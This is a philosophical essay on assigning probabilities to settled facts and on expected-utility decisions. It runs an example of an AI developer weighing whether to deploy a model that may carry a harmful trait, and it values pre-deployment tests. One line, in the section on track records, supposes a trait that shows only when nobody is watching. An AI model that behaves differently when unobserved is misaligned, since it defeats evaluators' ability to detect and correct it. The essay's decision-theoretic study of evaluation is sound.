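Ramsey, who could not find Keynes's probability relations, proposed in 1926 to measure beliefs by how people act on them. De Finetti's measure is the price at which a person would either buy or sell a bet. For example, if a ticket pays £100 in the event that a certain ship has sunk, and an underwriter would either buy or sell it for £2, the underwriter's credence that the ship has sunk is 2%.

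The price someone actually puts on a bet may not match their degree of belief. People may name a false price to get a better deal, and a large bet on sleeping well tonight may keep someone awake. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended, but he could not have used the money then. The value of money also varies with how much a person has. De Finetti therefore suggested keeping the prizes small, though Ramsey had noticed that people may not bother about small sums.

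Comparison with an urn avoids the trouble with money. The underwriter can have £100 if the ship has sunk, or £100 if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 balls is red. If 5 of the balls are red, suppose the underwriter picks the urn, and if only 1 is red, the ship. With 2 red balls, the underwriter doesn't mind which. The credence that the ship has sunk is then 2%. The prize is the same on both sides, so its value to the underwriter drops out. The urn needs no physical chance either. Someone could have drawn the ball yesterday and put it in a drawer, as long as the underwriter is equally confident of each ball. (A person who can't choose anywhere between 1 red ball and 4 may have a range of credences and no single one.)

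These methods show what a person believes. Ramsey and de Finetti used the Dutch book to show that the beliefs are irrational. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person considers fair individually but that together guarantee a loss. Suppose an underwriter's credence is 10% that a missing ship sank in a storm, 5% that pirates seized it, and 12% that one or the other happened. The last figure should be 15%, because the two fates exclude each other. A client buys a "storm or pirates" ticket from the underwriter for £120, and sells the underwriter a "storm" ticket for £100 and a "pirates" ticket for £50. Each ticket pays £1,000 if it wins.

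| Underwriter's position | Storm | Pirates | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices received and paid (£120 − £150) | −£30 | −£30 | −£30 |
| Won on the separate tickets | £1,000 | £1,000 | £0 |
| Paid out on the joint ticket | −£1,000 | −£1,000 | £0 |
| Total | −£30 | −£30 | −£30 |

The client makes £30 without knowing anything about the ship. The loss doesn't depend on a long series of voyages or on the ship's fate still being open. A further theorem, which John Kemeny published in 1955, completes the argument by showing that nobody can make a Dutch book against a person whose credences obey the probability axioms. Philosophers call such credences coherent.

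The underwriter can refuse to trade, but Ramsey's own comment suggests a better way to understand the argument. A person with such credences would choose differently depending on exactly how the options were offered, which Ramsey called absurd. The £30 is a sign that the underwriter values the same thing at both £120 and £150.

For de Finetti, a credence in a settled fact can therefore be wrong only in combination with the person's other credences. The superstitious gambler is coherent if he gives heads 95% and tails 5%, and no Dutch book can be made against him. Two people with the same evidence can have credences that differ by any amount. De Finetti's followers add one rule for learning, called conditioning. When a person becomes certain of E and of nothing stronger, their new credence in X should equal their old credence in X given E.

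This rule often brings people's degrees of belief closer together, but it may not do so before they have to act. Suppose a test is 18 times as likely to come out positive when a suspicion is true as when it is false. One person starts at 50% and another at 5%. After one positive result, they are at about 95% and 49%. After a second, independent one, they are at 99.7% and 94%. If there is only time for one test, they may still make opposite decisions, even though neither has broken a rule.

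### Letting the evidence fix the credence

Objective Bayesians find that much freedom unacceptable. Jaynes agreed with Ramsey and de Finetti that a probability describes a state of information and not a physical quantity, but he wanted the information to determine the number. His main tool was the principle of maximum entropy. Among all the assignments that fit what one knows, one should choose the assignment with the highest entropy,

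−Σ p_i log p_i

which is greatest when the probabilities are most evenly spread. Suppose someone knows that a prize is behind one of three doors, and that in past games it was behind door A 40% of the time. If that fixes door A at 0.4, the other doors have to share 0.6. Giving them 0.3 each has an entropy of about 1.09 (using natural logarithms), while giving them 0.5 and 0.1 has an entropy of about 0.94 and favours one door for no reason. So each gets 0.3.

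In Jon Williamson's 2010 version, credences should obey the probability axioms, match the evidence, and otherwise be spread evenly over the basic possibilities. On this view the superstitious gambler is wrong about the covered coin, since nothing in his evidence favours heads.

For objective Bayesians, as for Keynes, a credence in a settled fact is right or wrong because of its relation to the evidence, but it is still a person's credence. Jaynes held that rational people with the same information must have the same credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places Jon Williamson a little short of the most extreme view, on which evidence always fixes exactly one number. Both positions still face the difficulty with the cubes. Credences spread evenly over lengths are not spread evenly over volumes, so people who start from different basic possibilities can still reach different numbers.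 Objective Bayesians have a good answer for coins and doors, but a much weaker one where there is no natural list of possibilities.

### From a known chance to a belief about one case

Some evidence is about physical probabilities, and even people who disagree about everything else tend to agree on how to use it. Lewis (1980), in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, stated the rule as the Principal Principle. In the form that Masterton (2013), in *Understanding Admissibility*, gives, let C be any reasonable initial credence function, and let E be any admissible evidence that is compatible with the chance of A at time t being x. Then

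C(A | the chance of A at t is x, and E) = x

Evidence is admissible if it bears on A only through A's chance. Someone who knows that a coin has a one-half chance of heads should therefore be 50% confident of heads, even after seeing it land tails six times in a row. Peter Vranas imagines a crystal ball that gives the chance of an event along with a lot of other information about chances and the past. A person should set their credence equal to the chance and disregard the rest.

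The principle does not apply when the evidence includes news of the outcome, an exception that is crucial for settled facts. For example, a person who knows that the toss landed heads should be certain of heads, even though the toss had a one-half chance of landing heads.

Suppose one applies the principle to the covered coin as it is now. Its present chance of showing heads is 0 or 1, so someone who knew that chance would know how the coin landed. Someone who doesn't know it has to average over the two possibilities:

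C(heads) = C(chance is 1) × 1 + C(chance is 0) × 0 = C(chance is 1)

But being confident that the chance is now 1 is the same as being confident that the coin shows heads, so the principle only gives the bystander the credence they already had.

The principle works better with the chance before the toss, as long as the bystander has learned nothing since then that bears on the result. For the flagged fuse, the principle sets only the electrician's starting credence, at 2%. The flag is inadmissible because it is evidence about this particular fuse, and conditioning on it raises that credence to 27%.

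The principle also doesn't explain why chance should guide belief. *From Chance to Credence* derives part of an answer from Lewis's account of chance. If the best theory of the world gives heads a probability of 0.5 on every toss, and a good theory has to fit the world, then about half of all tosses land heads. Absent further information, a person should then be 50% confident that any given toss lands heads. This argument supports only part of the principle, because some chancy events have few or no duplicates. New evidence can also override knowledge of a frequency more easily than knowledge of a chance. If someone knows that exactly 5 of 10 tosses land heads, and sees the first 5 do so, they should be sure that the sixth lands tails. If they know only that each toss has a 0.5 chance of heads, seeing those five heads should leave them 50% confident that the sixth lands heads.

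Max Albert rejects even the step from a frequency to a single case. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach had argued that frequencies mean nothing for a single case on the frequentist's own theory but become relevant once a Bayesian uses them. In *Should Bayesians Bet Where Frequentists Fear to Tread?* (2022), Albert argues that no Bayesian solution, including theirs, can work. One might agree because a person can know that 3 of 200 sealed boxes contain a ring, obey every axiom of probability, and still be 90% confident that the box on the table is one of the three.

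The best reply uses de Finetti's own ideas. Suppose the person has no information that distinguishes one box from another, and so has the same credence c that each box contains a ring. The 200 credences add up to the expected number of rings, which is 3 because the person is certain that there are 3 rings. So 200c = 3, and c must be 1.5%. This derivation requires neither a frequentist theory of the single case nor a random draw of a box.

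Albert could answer that the result came from the equal credences rather than the frequency. This is a fair point against de Finetti, who had no rule against favouring the box on the table. But the frequency was also needed, because without it c could have had any value. If it is unreasonable to favour one box for no reason, as objective Bayesians hold, then the frequency matters to every reasonable person who can't tell the boxes apart. Once the box on the table rattles, the argument no longer applies and the reference class problem returns.

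### Scores and track records

If an underwriter gives a 2% probability that a ship has sunk, and divers then find the wreck, the 2% may still have been right, because about one in fifty propositions that deserve 2% should turn out to be true. A single outcome can refute only a credence of 0 or 1, though it can count towards a score of how accurate someone's credences are.

A scoring rule gives a penalty that depends on the credence and the truth. A well-known one, the Brier rule, uses the square of the distance between them. With the wreck found, the underwriter's penalty is (1 − 0.02)² = 0.96, while a rival who said 20% gets 0.64. Had the ship been safe, the penalties would have been 0.0004 and 0.04. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, gives the standard condition for a good rule, which is that it should be strictly proper. This means that a person who wants the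 lowest expected penalty always does best by reporting their actual credence. Someone whose credence is p and who reports x expects a Brier penalty of

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)²

and this is smallest when x = p. Using the plain distance instead of its square would spoil this. Someone whose credence is 2% would expect a penalty of 0.039 for reporting 2% and only 0.02 for reporting zero. A rule like that would teach people to round small risks down to nothing.

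Scoring also provides an argument for the probability axioms that doesn't involve bets. Suppose someone is 60% confident that the ship sank and 60% confident that it didn't. Their total Brier penalty is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether or not it sank. With 50% confidence in each, it would have been 0.50. Joyce showed in 1998, extending a theorem of de Finetti's, that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is closer to the truth however the world turns out.

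A long record can count against a person much more strongly than a single outcome can. A person is well calibrated if about 2% of the propositions to which they give 2% are true, about 30% of those to which they give 30%, and so on. Ramsey similarly held that a person's confidence that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome should generally equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are. If an underwriter gives a probability of 2% to each of 500 ships having sunk, about 10 should have sunk. If 40 did, and the losses were independent of one another, the odds against this happening to a well-calibrated underwriter are more than a billion to one. This shows only that something is wrong with the underwriter's method, since many of the individual 2% figures may have been reasonable.

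Calibration alone is too weak a test of a forecaster. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day is well calibrated. A second forecaster, who looks at the clouds first, is also well calibrated but has a lower average Brier penalty, 0.17 compared with 0.21.

A record of past estimates also provides little evidence about the accuracy of very small probabilities unless the record is very long. Someone who gives 0.5% to each of 200 independent propositions should expect one of them to be true, but would see three or more about 8% of the time even if the 0.5% were right. The AI developer's decision depends on whether the probability is above or below 0.99%, so a record would need a great many similar estimates to settle it. The record would also have to show whether each proposition was true. Searchers may eventually find a missing ship, but a trait that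 shows only when nobody is watching may never be detected.

### Facts that the evidence already entails

A person could discover some settled facts by thinking alone, though not how the covered coin landed. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer with an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows the program may still be unsure of the output because they didn't see the coin toss that fixed the input. Or they may know everything about the machine but not have worked out the answer, as when the program calculates whether a distant digit of pi is odd or even. The AI developer is partly in this second position, since the model's weights determine how it responds to any given input.

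Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about provable mathematical claims. Let φ be the claim that the 10^100th decimal digit of pi is a 7, and suppose it is true. Then φ follows from the axioms of arithmetic, and the probability axioms require at least as much confidence in a conclusion as in what entails it. A perfect reasoner would therefore be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. A sensible person who gives φ a probability of 10% violates it and is also open to a Dutch book. If they sell a ticket for £10 that pays £100 if φ is true, they lose £90 in every logically possible world.

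Ian Hacking pointed out in 1967 that this argument depends on which worlds count as possible. Pettigrew develops this idea by calling a world personally possible for someone if they haven't yet ruled it out by observation, reasoning or anything else they have done. On his account, credences are irrational if they lead to a loss in every personally possible world. For someone who hasn't worked out the digit, it is a 7 in some personally possible worlds and not in others, so selling the ticket for £10 doesn't lead to a loss in all of them.

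The rules then become stricter as a person reasons. Suppose someone is 30% confident of A and 20% confident of B. If they haven't noticed how a third sentence, C, relates to A and B, they may have any credence in C. Once they see that C means "A or B", that credence must be between 30% and 50%. Once they also see that A and B can't both be true, it must be exactly 50%. Sinan Dogramaci worries that such rules are empty, because anything might be false for somebody. Pettigrew replies that they still bind the people who have done the reasoning. He still requires full logical omniscience of ideal agents with unlimited memory and computing power.

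Hacking's relaxation permits a credence of 10% that the digit is 7, but it also permits 90%, as long as the ten credences add up to 1. Garrabrant and colleagues require more. They treat a reasoner's credences as market prices that change daily, where a share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process proves more and more theorems. Traders place orders based on the prices, using any strategy that a computer can work out in a time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of the day.

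A trader exploits the market if they can make unlimited gains while risking only a limited loss. For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader risks 50 cents a day until the proof appears, then makes a sure profit of 50 cents on every new share, forever. A market that no such trader can exploit is a logical inductor. This is a weaker form of the Dutch book test that a limited reasoner can pass, and Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can pass it.

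A logical inductor's prices must eventually reflect any pattern in mathematics that a fast program could find, because otherwise a trader could use the pattern to make money indefinitely. Its prices therefore become consistent with one another in the limit, and it learns to give high prices to many theorems long before they are proved. It is also well calibrated in the long run. If the digits of pi are hard to predict, its price for "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows, which gives a theoretical basis for the sensible person's number.

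Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't select which questions to work on. Its guarantees hold only in the limit, or after a time for which the known bounds are poor. They call it "a theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical account" of logical uncertainty.

For someone who needs a probability today, logical induction has a more serious problem than speed, because being a logical inductor doesn't constrain the probability a reasoner assigns to φ today. A trader can make only a limited amount from a limited number of bad prices, and a limited gain doesn't count as exploitation. A logical inductor whose prices were changed to nonsense for the first million days would therefore still satisfy the definition. Anyone who wants to defend 10% as the probability that the 10^100th digit is a seven needs a more ordinary reason,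 such as that sevens make up about a tenth of the digits computed so far and nobody knows a shortcut to the later ones.

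## Is expected utility defined without a physical chance?

A settled fact can have a credence or an evidential probability of, say, 2%, but neither is a physical chance. Someone could object that they therefore don't belong in the expected utility formula.

1. An act has an expected utility only if each of its possible outcomes has a probability.
2. Only physical probabilities count for this purpose.
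3. A settled fact has a physical probability of 0 or 1, or has none.
4. So when an act's outcome depends on a settled fact, its expected utility is either undefined or equal to the utility of the actual outcome, which the person choosing doesn't know.

For the AI developer, the expected utility of deploying would then be −1000, 10, or undefined. The same argument applies to the underwriter, the doctor and the cook with the egg, so if it is sound, a lot of ordinary decision-making rests on a mistake.

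The third premise is hard to deny. Lewis and Bradley give settled facts a chance of 0 or 1, and von Mises gives single cases no probability. One can instead use the chance that the process had of producing the fact, as Albert's electrician can with a fuse from a known machine, but nobody knows that chance for the training of a particular AI model.

The first premise is close to a definition. Some comparisons need no probabilities, for example when one test is better than another whether or not the model has the trait. Some decision rules also need no single probability, but they are alternatives to expected utility, not ways of calculating it.

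Ramsey, de Finetti and the American statistician Leonard Savage reject the second premise because they think P can be a person's credence. Keynes and Jaynes reject it because they think P can measure what the evidence supports. Von Mises refused to discuss one individual's probability of death, which leads naturally towards the premise. Albert has some sympathy with it because he thinks people have a reason to follow known propensities that doesn't apply to their own credences.

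The premise has some merit. If any credence will do, the superstitious gambler who is 95% confident of heads gets a positive expected value from paying £90 for a £100 bet on the covered coin, which seems too easy. But his mistake is ignoring his evidence, so the example supports evidential probability at least as well as it supports chance.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Wesley Salmon the standard that people should be able to find out, at least in principle, what the probabilities are. Physical probability also does badly by this standard, because the developer can find out that H now has a chance of 0 only by finding out that the model lacks the trait, and then no longer needs a probability.

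The answer also depends on what "defined" means. A sum is mathematically meaningful if every term in it is a number, uniquely fixed if only one number would be correct, and binding if a rational person would be making a mistake by choosing against it. The sceptical argument is about mathematical meaning, and I think it is plainly wrong. If the developer uses 0.5% for H, the expected utility of deploying is 4.95, whatever the 0.5% measures. It is harder to say whether anything fixes the 0.5% and whether the developer has to act on the result. The theorems behind expected utility bear on both questions.

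### Probabilities taken as given

The University of Pittsburgh's *Anscombe & Aumann Subjective Expected Utility* (2025) gives a standard version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. It starts with a finite list of outcomes x₁, …, xₙ. A lottery is any list of numbers π₁, …, πₙ that are not negative and add up to 1. Someone's preferences among lotteries satisfy four axioms if and only if there is a function v for which they always prefer the lottery with the higher value of

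Σ πᵢ v(xᵢ)

Under the completeness axiom, the person can compare any two lotteries. Under transitivity, if they like L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, they like L at least as much as N. Under independence, if they prefer L to M, they also prefer a half chance of L to a half chance of M when the other half is the same in both, and the same holds for other proportions. Under the Archimedean axiom, no outcome is so good or so bad that it outweighs the others at every probability above zero. A developer who would refuse to release a model given any chance above zero that it is harmful violates this last axiom.

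The theorem also gives meaning to the developer's utilities. If a harmful release has utility −1000, a safe release 10 and holding back 0, then the developer is indifferent between holding back and a lottery that gives the harmful release with probability 10/1010 and the safe one with probability 1000/1010. The utilities therefore set the break-even probability at about 0.99% before anyone assigns a probability to H.

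The proof doesn't require the π's to be chances. Von Neumann and Morgenstern read them as long-run frequencies, but they noted in a footnote that anyone who objected could put probability and preference into one set of axioms. Their theorem therefore doesn't support the second premise. It also doesn't help someone who doesn't yet have a probability for H. As *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains, von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed objective probability and derived utility, while Savage found axioms that yield both.

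### Savage's construction

In 1954 Savage started with only a set of states (descriptions of the world that leave out nothing relevant), a set of consequences, a set of acts that each assign a consequence to every state, and a person's ranking of those acts by preference. His theory covered settled facts from the start. Time plays no formal part in it, and his own examples of things to be uncertain about included yesterday's noon temperature in Chicago and the decimal expansion of pi.

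Savage's first postulate is that the ranking of acts is complete and transitive. He introduced his next idea, the sure-thing principle, with the example of a businessman considering whether to buy a property before an election. The businessman would buy if he knew that the Republican would win, and also if he knew that the Democrat would, so he should buy even though he doesn't know who will win.

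In *The Sure-Thing Principle*, Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) describe the principle as an informal condition that motivates two of Savage's formal postulates. One is separability, which requires that a comparison between two acts not depend on states where both have the same consequence.

| | Ship arrived | Ship delayed | Ship sunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract 1 | £100 | £0 | £50 |
| Contract 2 | £40 | £90 | £50 |
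| Contract 3 | £100 | £0 | £500 |
| Contract 4 | £40 | £90 | £500 |

Contracts 1 and 2 pay the same if the ship has sunk, so the merchant should choose between them by considering only the cases where it hasn't. The same is true of contracts 3 and 4, which pay the same as 1 and 2 respectively in those cases. A merchant who prefers contract 1 to contract 2 should therefore prefer contract 3 to contract 4.

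The other postulate is state-independence. If the merchant prefers one consequence to another, learning what happened to the ship shouldn't reverse that preference or reduce it to indifference.

Savage could then define "more probable" in terms of choices. If a person would rather win a prize if A occurs than if B occurs, then A is more probable for that person. For this definition to work, the person must make the same choice for every prize worth having, and at least one such prize must exist. Savage made each condition a postulate.

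So far this gives an order but no numbers. Savage's sixth postulate lets a person divide the world into events as improbable as they like, which he illustrated with a long series of coin tosses. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences. A person who sees no difference between heads and tails will find them all equally probable, so the coin, like the underwriter's urn, doesn't need a physical chance. If the developer thinks H more probable than any five of these sequences together but less probable than any six, then the developer's probability for H is between 5/1024 and 6/1024, or between 0.49% and 0.59%. Twenty tosses would narrow this range to a width of about one in a million.

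With numerical probabilities available, Savage proved that a person must be indifferent between any two acts that give the same consequences with the same probabilities. Acts can then be treated as lotteries, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's method supplies the utilities. (A seventh postulate extends the result to acts with infinitely many consequences.) The person prefers act f to act g exactly when

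Σ P(s) u(f(s)) > Σ P(s) u(g(s))

where the sums run over the states s. As lecture notes from Columbia University point out, the probabilities are unique, and the utilities are unique except for the choice of zero and unit. A physical chance doesn't appear anywhere in the construction, so if the postulates are reasonable, the sceptic's second premise is false.

### A bet on H and a bet on an urn

In 1963, Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann found a shorter route by combining both kinds of uncertainty. In their set-up, a horse race determines which roulette ticket a person gets, and the roulette wheel has known odds. The HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach* shows that their first four axioms are von Neumann and Morgenstern's, applied to these two-stage acts. If the prizes are also required to be worth the same whichever horse wins, the wheel's known odds give a scale for measuring the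 person's probabilities for the horses.

H is like a race that has already been run, with the result in a sealed envelope. We can measure the developer's probability for H as we measured the underwriter's for the sinking, by comparing a bet on H with a bet on a draw from an urn that offers the same prize.

The decision about deployment needs only one urn, with 1,010 balls, 10 of them red. If the developer would rather bet on red than on H, the developer considers H less probable than 10/1010, and deploying has a positive expected utility. If the developer would rather bet on H, the model should stay in the laboratory. Many people who couldn't put a number on H could probably still choose between these bets, although some would not know which to pick.

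The urn doesn't require physical chance. As with Savage's coin, the developer only has to consider the balls equally likely to be drawn. *A Subjective Spin on Roulette Wheels* (2003) goes further and defines mixtures of acts from preferences alone. These mixtures obey the same algebra as Anscombe and Aumann's, so theorists can keep the convenience of a roulette wheel without assuming that one exists. Even if the wheel does have real chances, it only serves as a measuring scale, and what it measures need not be a physical chance.

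### What the theorems leave open

Savage's theorem shows that a person whose preferences satisfy his postulates acts as if maximising expected utility. But the probability function P in the theorem may not represent what the person believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* trace this point to Lyle Zynda in 2000 and to Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg in 2011. The person's preferences might satisfy the postulates but have little to do with their beliefs, or a different formula might describe their thinking better.

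For instance, a person's confidence in a claim could always be the square of the ordinary probability, and they could take the square root before multiplying by utility. They would have a confidence of 1/4 in heads and 1/4 in tails, but would make the same choices as someone with 1/2 in each. The encyclopedia replies that expected utility still seems to be the best explanation of such choices. That is a sensible reply about most people, but it isn't a proof.

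Encyclopedia.com's *Decision Theory* treats "as if" as part of the theory, not a defect, because expected utility is a standard for assessing choices and people can meet that standard without calculating. This leaves the developer with a different problem, because the theorem derives probabilities from preferences, but the developer starts with a probability for H and wants a decision. If the developer already had a complete ranking of acts, the question would be answered.

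Savage wanted to use the postulates to expose inconsistencies in his decisions and to settle complicated decisions by means of simpler ones. The developer could use them the same way, since someone with no idea whether to deploy may still have a clear view about the urn, and the postulates connect the two. The developer can still refuse the resulting conclusion by rejecting the sure-thing principle, or can accept all the postulates and restore consistency by changing the answer about the urn.

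The uniqueness of the probabilities also depends on an assumption, namely that each consequence has the same utility in every state. Compare two developers. The first gives H a probability of 0.5% and values deployment at −1000 if H is true and 10 if it isn't. The second gives H 2% and values deployment at −250 and about 10.15. Both get an expected utility of 4.95:

0.005 × (−1000) + 0.995 × 10 = 0.02 × (−250) + 0.98 × 10.15

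If, for every other consequence too, the second developer's utility is a quarter of the first's when H is true and about 1.5% larger when H is false, the two developers would make the same choice between any two acts. Savage's theorem singles out one probability by assuming that utilities don't vary with the state, so it can't show that this is the probability the person actually has.

This can distort the answer about the urn. Suppose the developer really is 2% confident of H, and the prize is a bonus from the company. If the model turns out to be harmful, the company will be in trouble and the bonus will be worth only 40% as much. The bet on H pays out only in that situation, so it looks worse than it should. The developer will be indifferent between the two bets when the share of red balls is

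(0.02 × 0.4) / (0.02 × 0.4 + 0.98 × 1) ≈ 0.81%

and this is below the break-even value, while 2% is above it. An interviewer who took the bets at face value would recommend deploying the model, and the developer's actual belief is a reason to hold it back.

Savage reached the same formula while working on a different problem. People can't consider the whole future when making a decision, so they isolate a "small world" with a few states and consequences. But the consequences in a small world, such as getting a bonus, are gambles about what happens afterwards. Savage showed that a small world can satisfy all his postulates and still give the wrong probabilities, because the value of its prizes may depend on the events in question. He thought this was unlikely in practice but admitted that he had no satisfactory test for it. In this case, the fairly simple remedy is to use a prize whose value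 doesn't depend on H, such as a small sum payable tomorrow. One still has to judge that its value doesn't depend on H, since the bets can't confirm it.

Binmore (2017) goes further in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, complaining that modern Bayesians apply Savage's theory everywhere, even though Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply it outside a small world. *Making decisions in large worlds* explains the distinction with two proverbs that Savage used. You can always look before you leap in a small world, but in a large one there are some bridges you can't cross until you come to them.

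I don't think this is a reason to abandon the calculation for H. Savage was objecting to the idea of planning one's entire life in advance, and he thought even a picnic was too complicated to plan in full. His answer was to work with small worlds and use judgment in choosing them. The developer's table, with two states and two acts, is about as small as a world can be. But Binmore's warning applies to what the table leaves out. The developer can consider one named trait in advance but can't list every harmful trait a model might have, so a probability of 0.5% for H is not an estimate of the probability that something is wrong with the model.

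### The miners

A rescue problem shows what goes wrong if probabilities for settled facts have to be 0 or 1. In *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) imagines rescuers who must act on rising floodwater before they can find out where some miners are. In the version that Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010) made well known in *Ifs and Oughts*, ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. Blocking a shaft sends all the water into the other. If they block neither, both shafts half fill, and only the lowest miner drowns.

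| Miners saved | Miners in A | Miners in B |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 |

If the evidence favours neither shaft, blocking A saves an expected 5 miners, blocking B saves 5 and blocking neither saves 9. The rescuers should block neither unless they become more than 90% confident that the miners are in a particular shaft, since 10 × 0.9 = 9.

The miners are already in one of the shafts, so the physical probability that they are in A is 0 or 1. If expected utility is calculated with that probability, the best act is to block whichever shaft they are in, and blocking neither is always second best. The rescuers know this without knowing where the miners are. So the physical reading rules out the act that almost everyone thinks is right, and the rescuers can't use it to work out what to do instead.

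Kolodny and MacFarlane discuss a similar view about "ought", on which people ought to do whatever is best in light of all the facts, known and unknown. They object that this "ought" is useless to someone deliberating. G. E. Moore suggested that people can be justified in acting on what is probably best, but that doesn't help here, because blocking neither shaft is certain not to be best, while blocking A has an even chance of being best.

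Moore's suggestion also fails in everyday cases. Speeding through a blind intersection on a quiet country road is very probably the best act in light of all the facts, because there is probably no car coming, but it is still reckless. If the only hazard were an equally probable mud puddle, speeding might be fine. The ranking of outcomes is the same in both cases and only the size of the possible loss differs, so the decision should depend on expected utilities and not just on which act will probably turn out best.

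Parfit handles the case by separating what is objectively right, given all the facts, from what is subjectively right, given what one has reason to believe. He thinks people should aim at what is subjectively right when they decide, and that a consequentialist should do so by maximising expected goodness.

Kolodny and MacFarlane aren't satisfied with a purely evidence-based "ought" either. If someone who knows the miners are in A tells the rescuers that they ought to block A, this adviser seems to disagree with them, though they were right about what their own evidence supported. In *The Case of the Miners*, Andrić (2013) leaves that argument to others but defends the evidence-based verdict on different grounds. If the rescuers block A on a guess and save all ten, they still took an irresponsible risk, and learning where the miners were doesn't change this. Oedipus, by contrast, judges that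 he acted wrongly once he learns whom he has killed and married.

This dispute is about what "ought" means, and neither side supports the sceptic. Both agree that the rescuers should block neither shaft until they know more. If the rescuers then hear from an adviser they trust, their evidence changes, and blocking A becomes the act with the highest expected utility.

The case also gives a way to measure the value of advice. Knowing for certain where the miners are would let the rescuers save ten instead of nine, so it is worth one life. A listening device that identifies the right shaft 95% of the time would save an expected 9.5, so it is worth half a life. Following a device that is right 80% of the time would save only an expected 8, so the rescuers would ignore it and block neither shaft, which makes it worth nothing.

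### Testing for H

The developer can value a test in the same way. Suppose the probability of H is 2% before testing, and the test catches 80% of harmful models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. There are four possible combinations of model type and test result.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| H true | 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.016 | 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004 |
| H false | 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049 | 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931 |

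The probability of a pass is 0.004 + 0.931 = 0.935. After a pass, the probability of H is 0.004/0.935, or about 0.43%, which is below the break-even value, so the developer should deploy. After a flag, the probability of H is 0.016/0.065, or about 25%, and deploying would have an expected utility of about −239.

Without the test, deploying at 2% has an expected utility of −10.2, so the developer would hold the model back and get 0. The plan "test, and deploy only on a pass" is worth

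0.004 × (−1000) + 0.931 × 10 = 5.31

which makes the test worth running at any cost up to 5.31. A perfect test would be worth 9.8. A free test can't make the developer worse off in expectation, because the developer can always ignore the result.

The plan has the same structure as blocking neither shaft.

| Plan | H true | H false | Expected utility at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy without testing | −1000 | 10 | −10.2 |
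| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test, deploy only on a pass | −200 | 9.5 | 5.31 |

The −200 is a 20% probability of missing the trait, times −1000, and the 9.5 is a 95% probability of a pass, times 10. Without testing, the developer would do better to hold back if H is true and to deploy if H is false. Someone who gives H a probability of 0 or 1 therefore never has a reason to test, even for free. This seems the most damaging result for the sceptic's second premise, since the purpose of medical tests, ship surveys and evaluations of AI models is to find out about settled facts.

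A test can still be too weak to change the decision. If it caught only half of harmful models, the probability of H after a pass would be 1.06%, just above the break-even value, and the developer would hold the model back whether or not it passed. With the other numbers unchanged, the test has to catch more than about 53% of harmful models to be useful.

The starting probability matters just as much. If it is 5% instead of 2%, a pass on the original test lowers the probability of H to about 1.1%, and the plan to deploy on a pass is worth −0.98. The decision changes at a starting probability of about 4.5%. A developer could estimate the test's error rates by running it on other models with and without a known trait, but that wouldn't supply the starting probability for this model. Two developers who start at 2% and 5% can satisfy Savage's postulates, agree on the test and its result, and still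 make opposite decisions about the same model.

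## Why maximise expected utility when there is only one trial?

Even with an agreed probability for H, it isn't obvious why an average over the possible outcomes should guide the decision, because the developer releases this model only once.

### One draw from a pack of cards

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, in *The Doctrine of Chances* (1878), imagined a man who has to draw one card from either of two packs. One pack has 25 red cards and one black card, and the other has 25 black cards and one red. A red card sends him to eternal happiness and a black card to eternal woe. He should draw from the mostly red pack, which gives him 25 chances in 26 of happiness. Peirce thought it would be folly to deny this, but he found it hard to explain why this is the right choice.

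For Peirce, a probability was the proportion of cases in which a kind of inference leads to the truth when people use it repeatedly. A single inference is either right or wrong. If the man chooses the red pack and draws the black card, he can say that he followed reason, but that would only show that his reason was worthless. If he draws a red card, it is a happy accident. People take many risks in a lifetime, but the number is still finite, so nobody can be certain that the results will match the probabilities. Peirce thought that a whole life differs from the single draw only in degree.

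Peirce concluded that "logic is rooted in the social principle", meaning that people can be logical only if they care about more than their own fate. If everyone who ever faced this choice took the red pack, about 25 in 26 of them would be saved, so someone who cares equally about all of them has a reason to take it. The man with the cards needn't be that selfless himself, as long as he chooses as such a person would.

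Hilary Putnam, in *Rationality in Decision Theory and in Ethics*, finds this incredible. In his version the packs have 25 cards, and readers who dislike immortality can substitute an easy death and a hard one. Someone facing torture would choose the better pack first and foremost to avoid being tortured, whatever they felt about humanity. Putnam also rejects the idea that people should follow the probabilities because they will succeed more often that way. If that were the only reason, an old man with few choices left would have less and less reason to be reasonable. Answering that the good outcome is more likely this time only repeats the advice to expect what is probable. Putnam thinks people have a primitive obligation to be reasonable, and he borrows Wittgenstein's image of the turned spade to say that he can justify it no further.

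The man with the cards knows the physical chance, which the sceptic about settled facts said the developer lacks, but Peirce's question still arises for him. Reading the 25/26 as a propensity of this particular draw doesn't answer it, because one can still ask why a strong tendency towards a result is a reason to bet on it once. So a physical chance doesn't by itself justify maximising expected utility, and in this respect a developer with an evidential probability of 0.5% is no worse off than the man with the cards.

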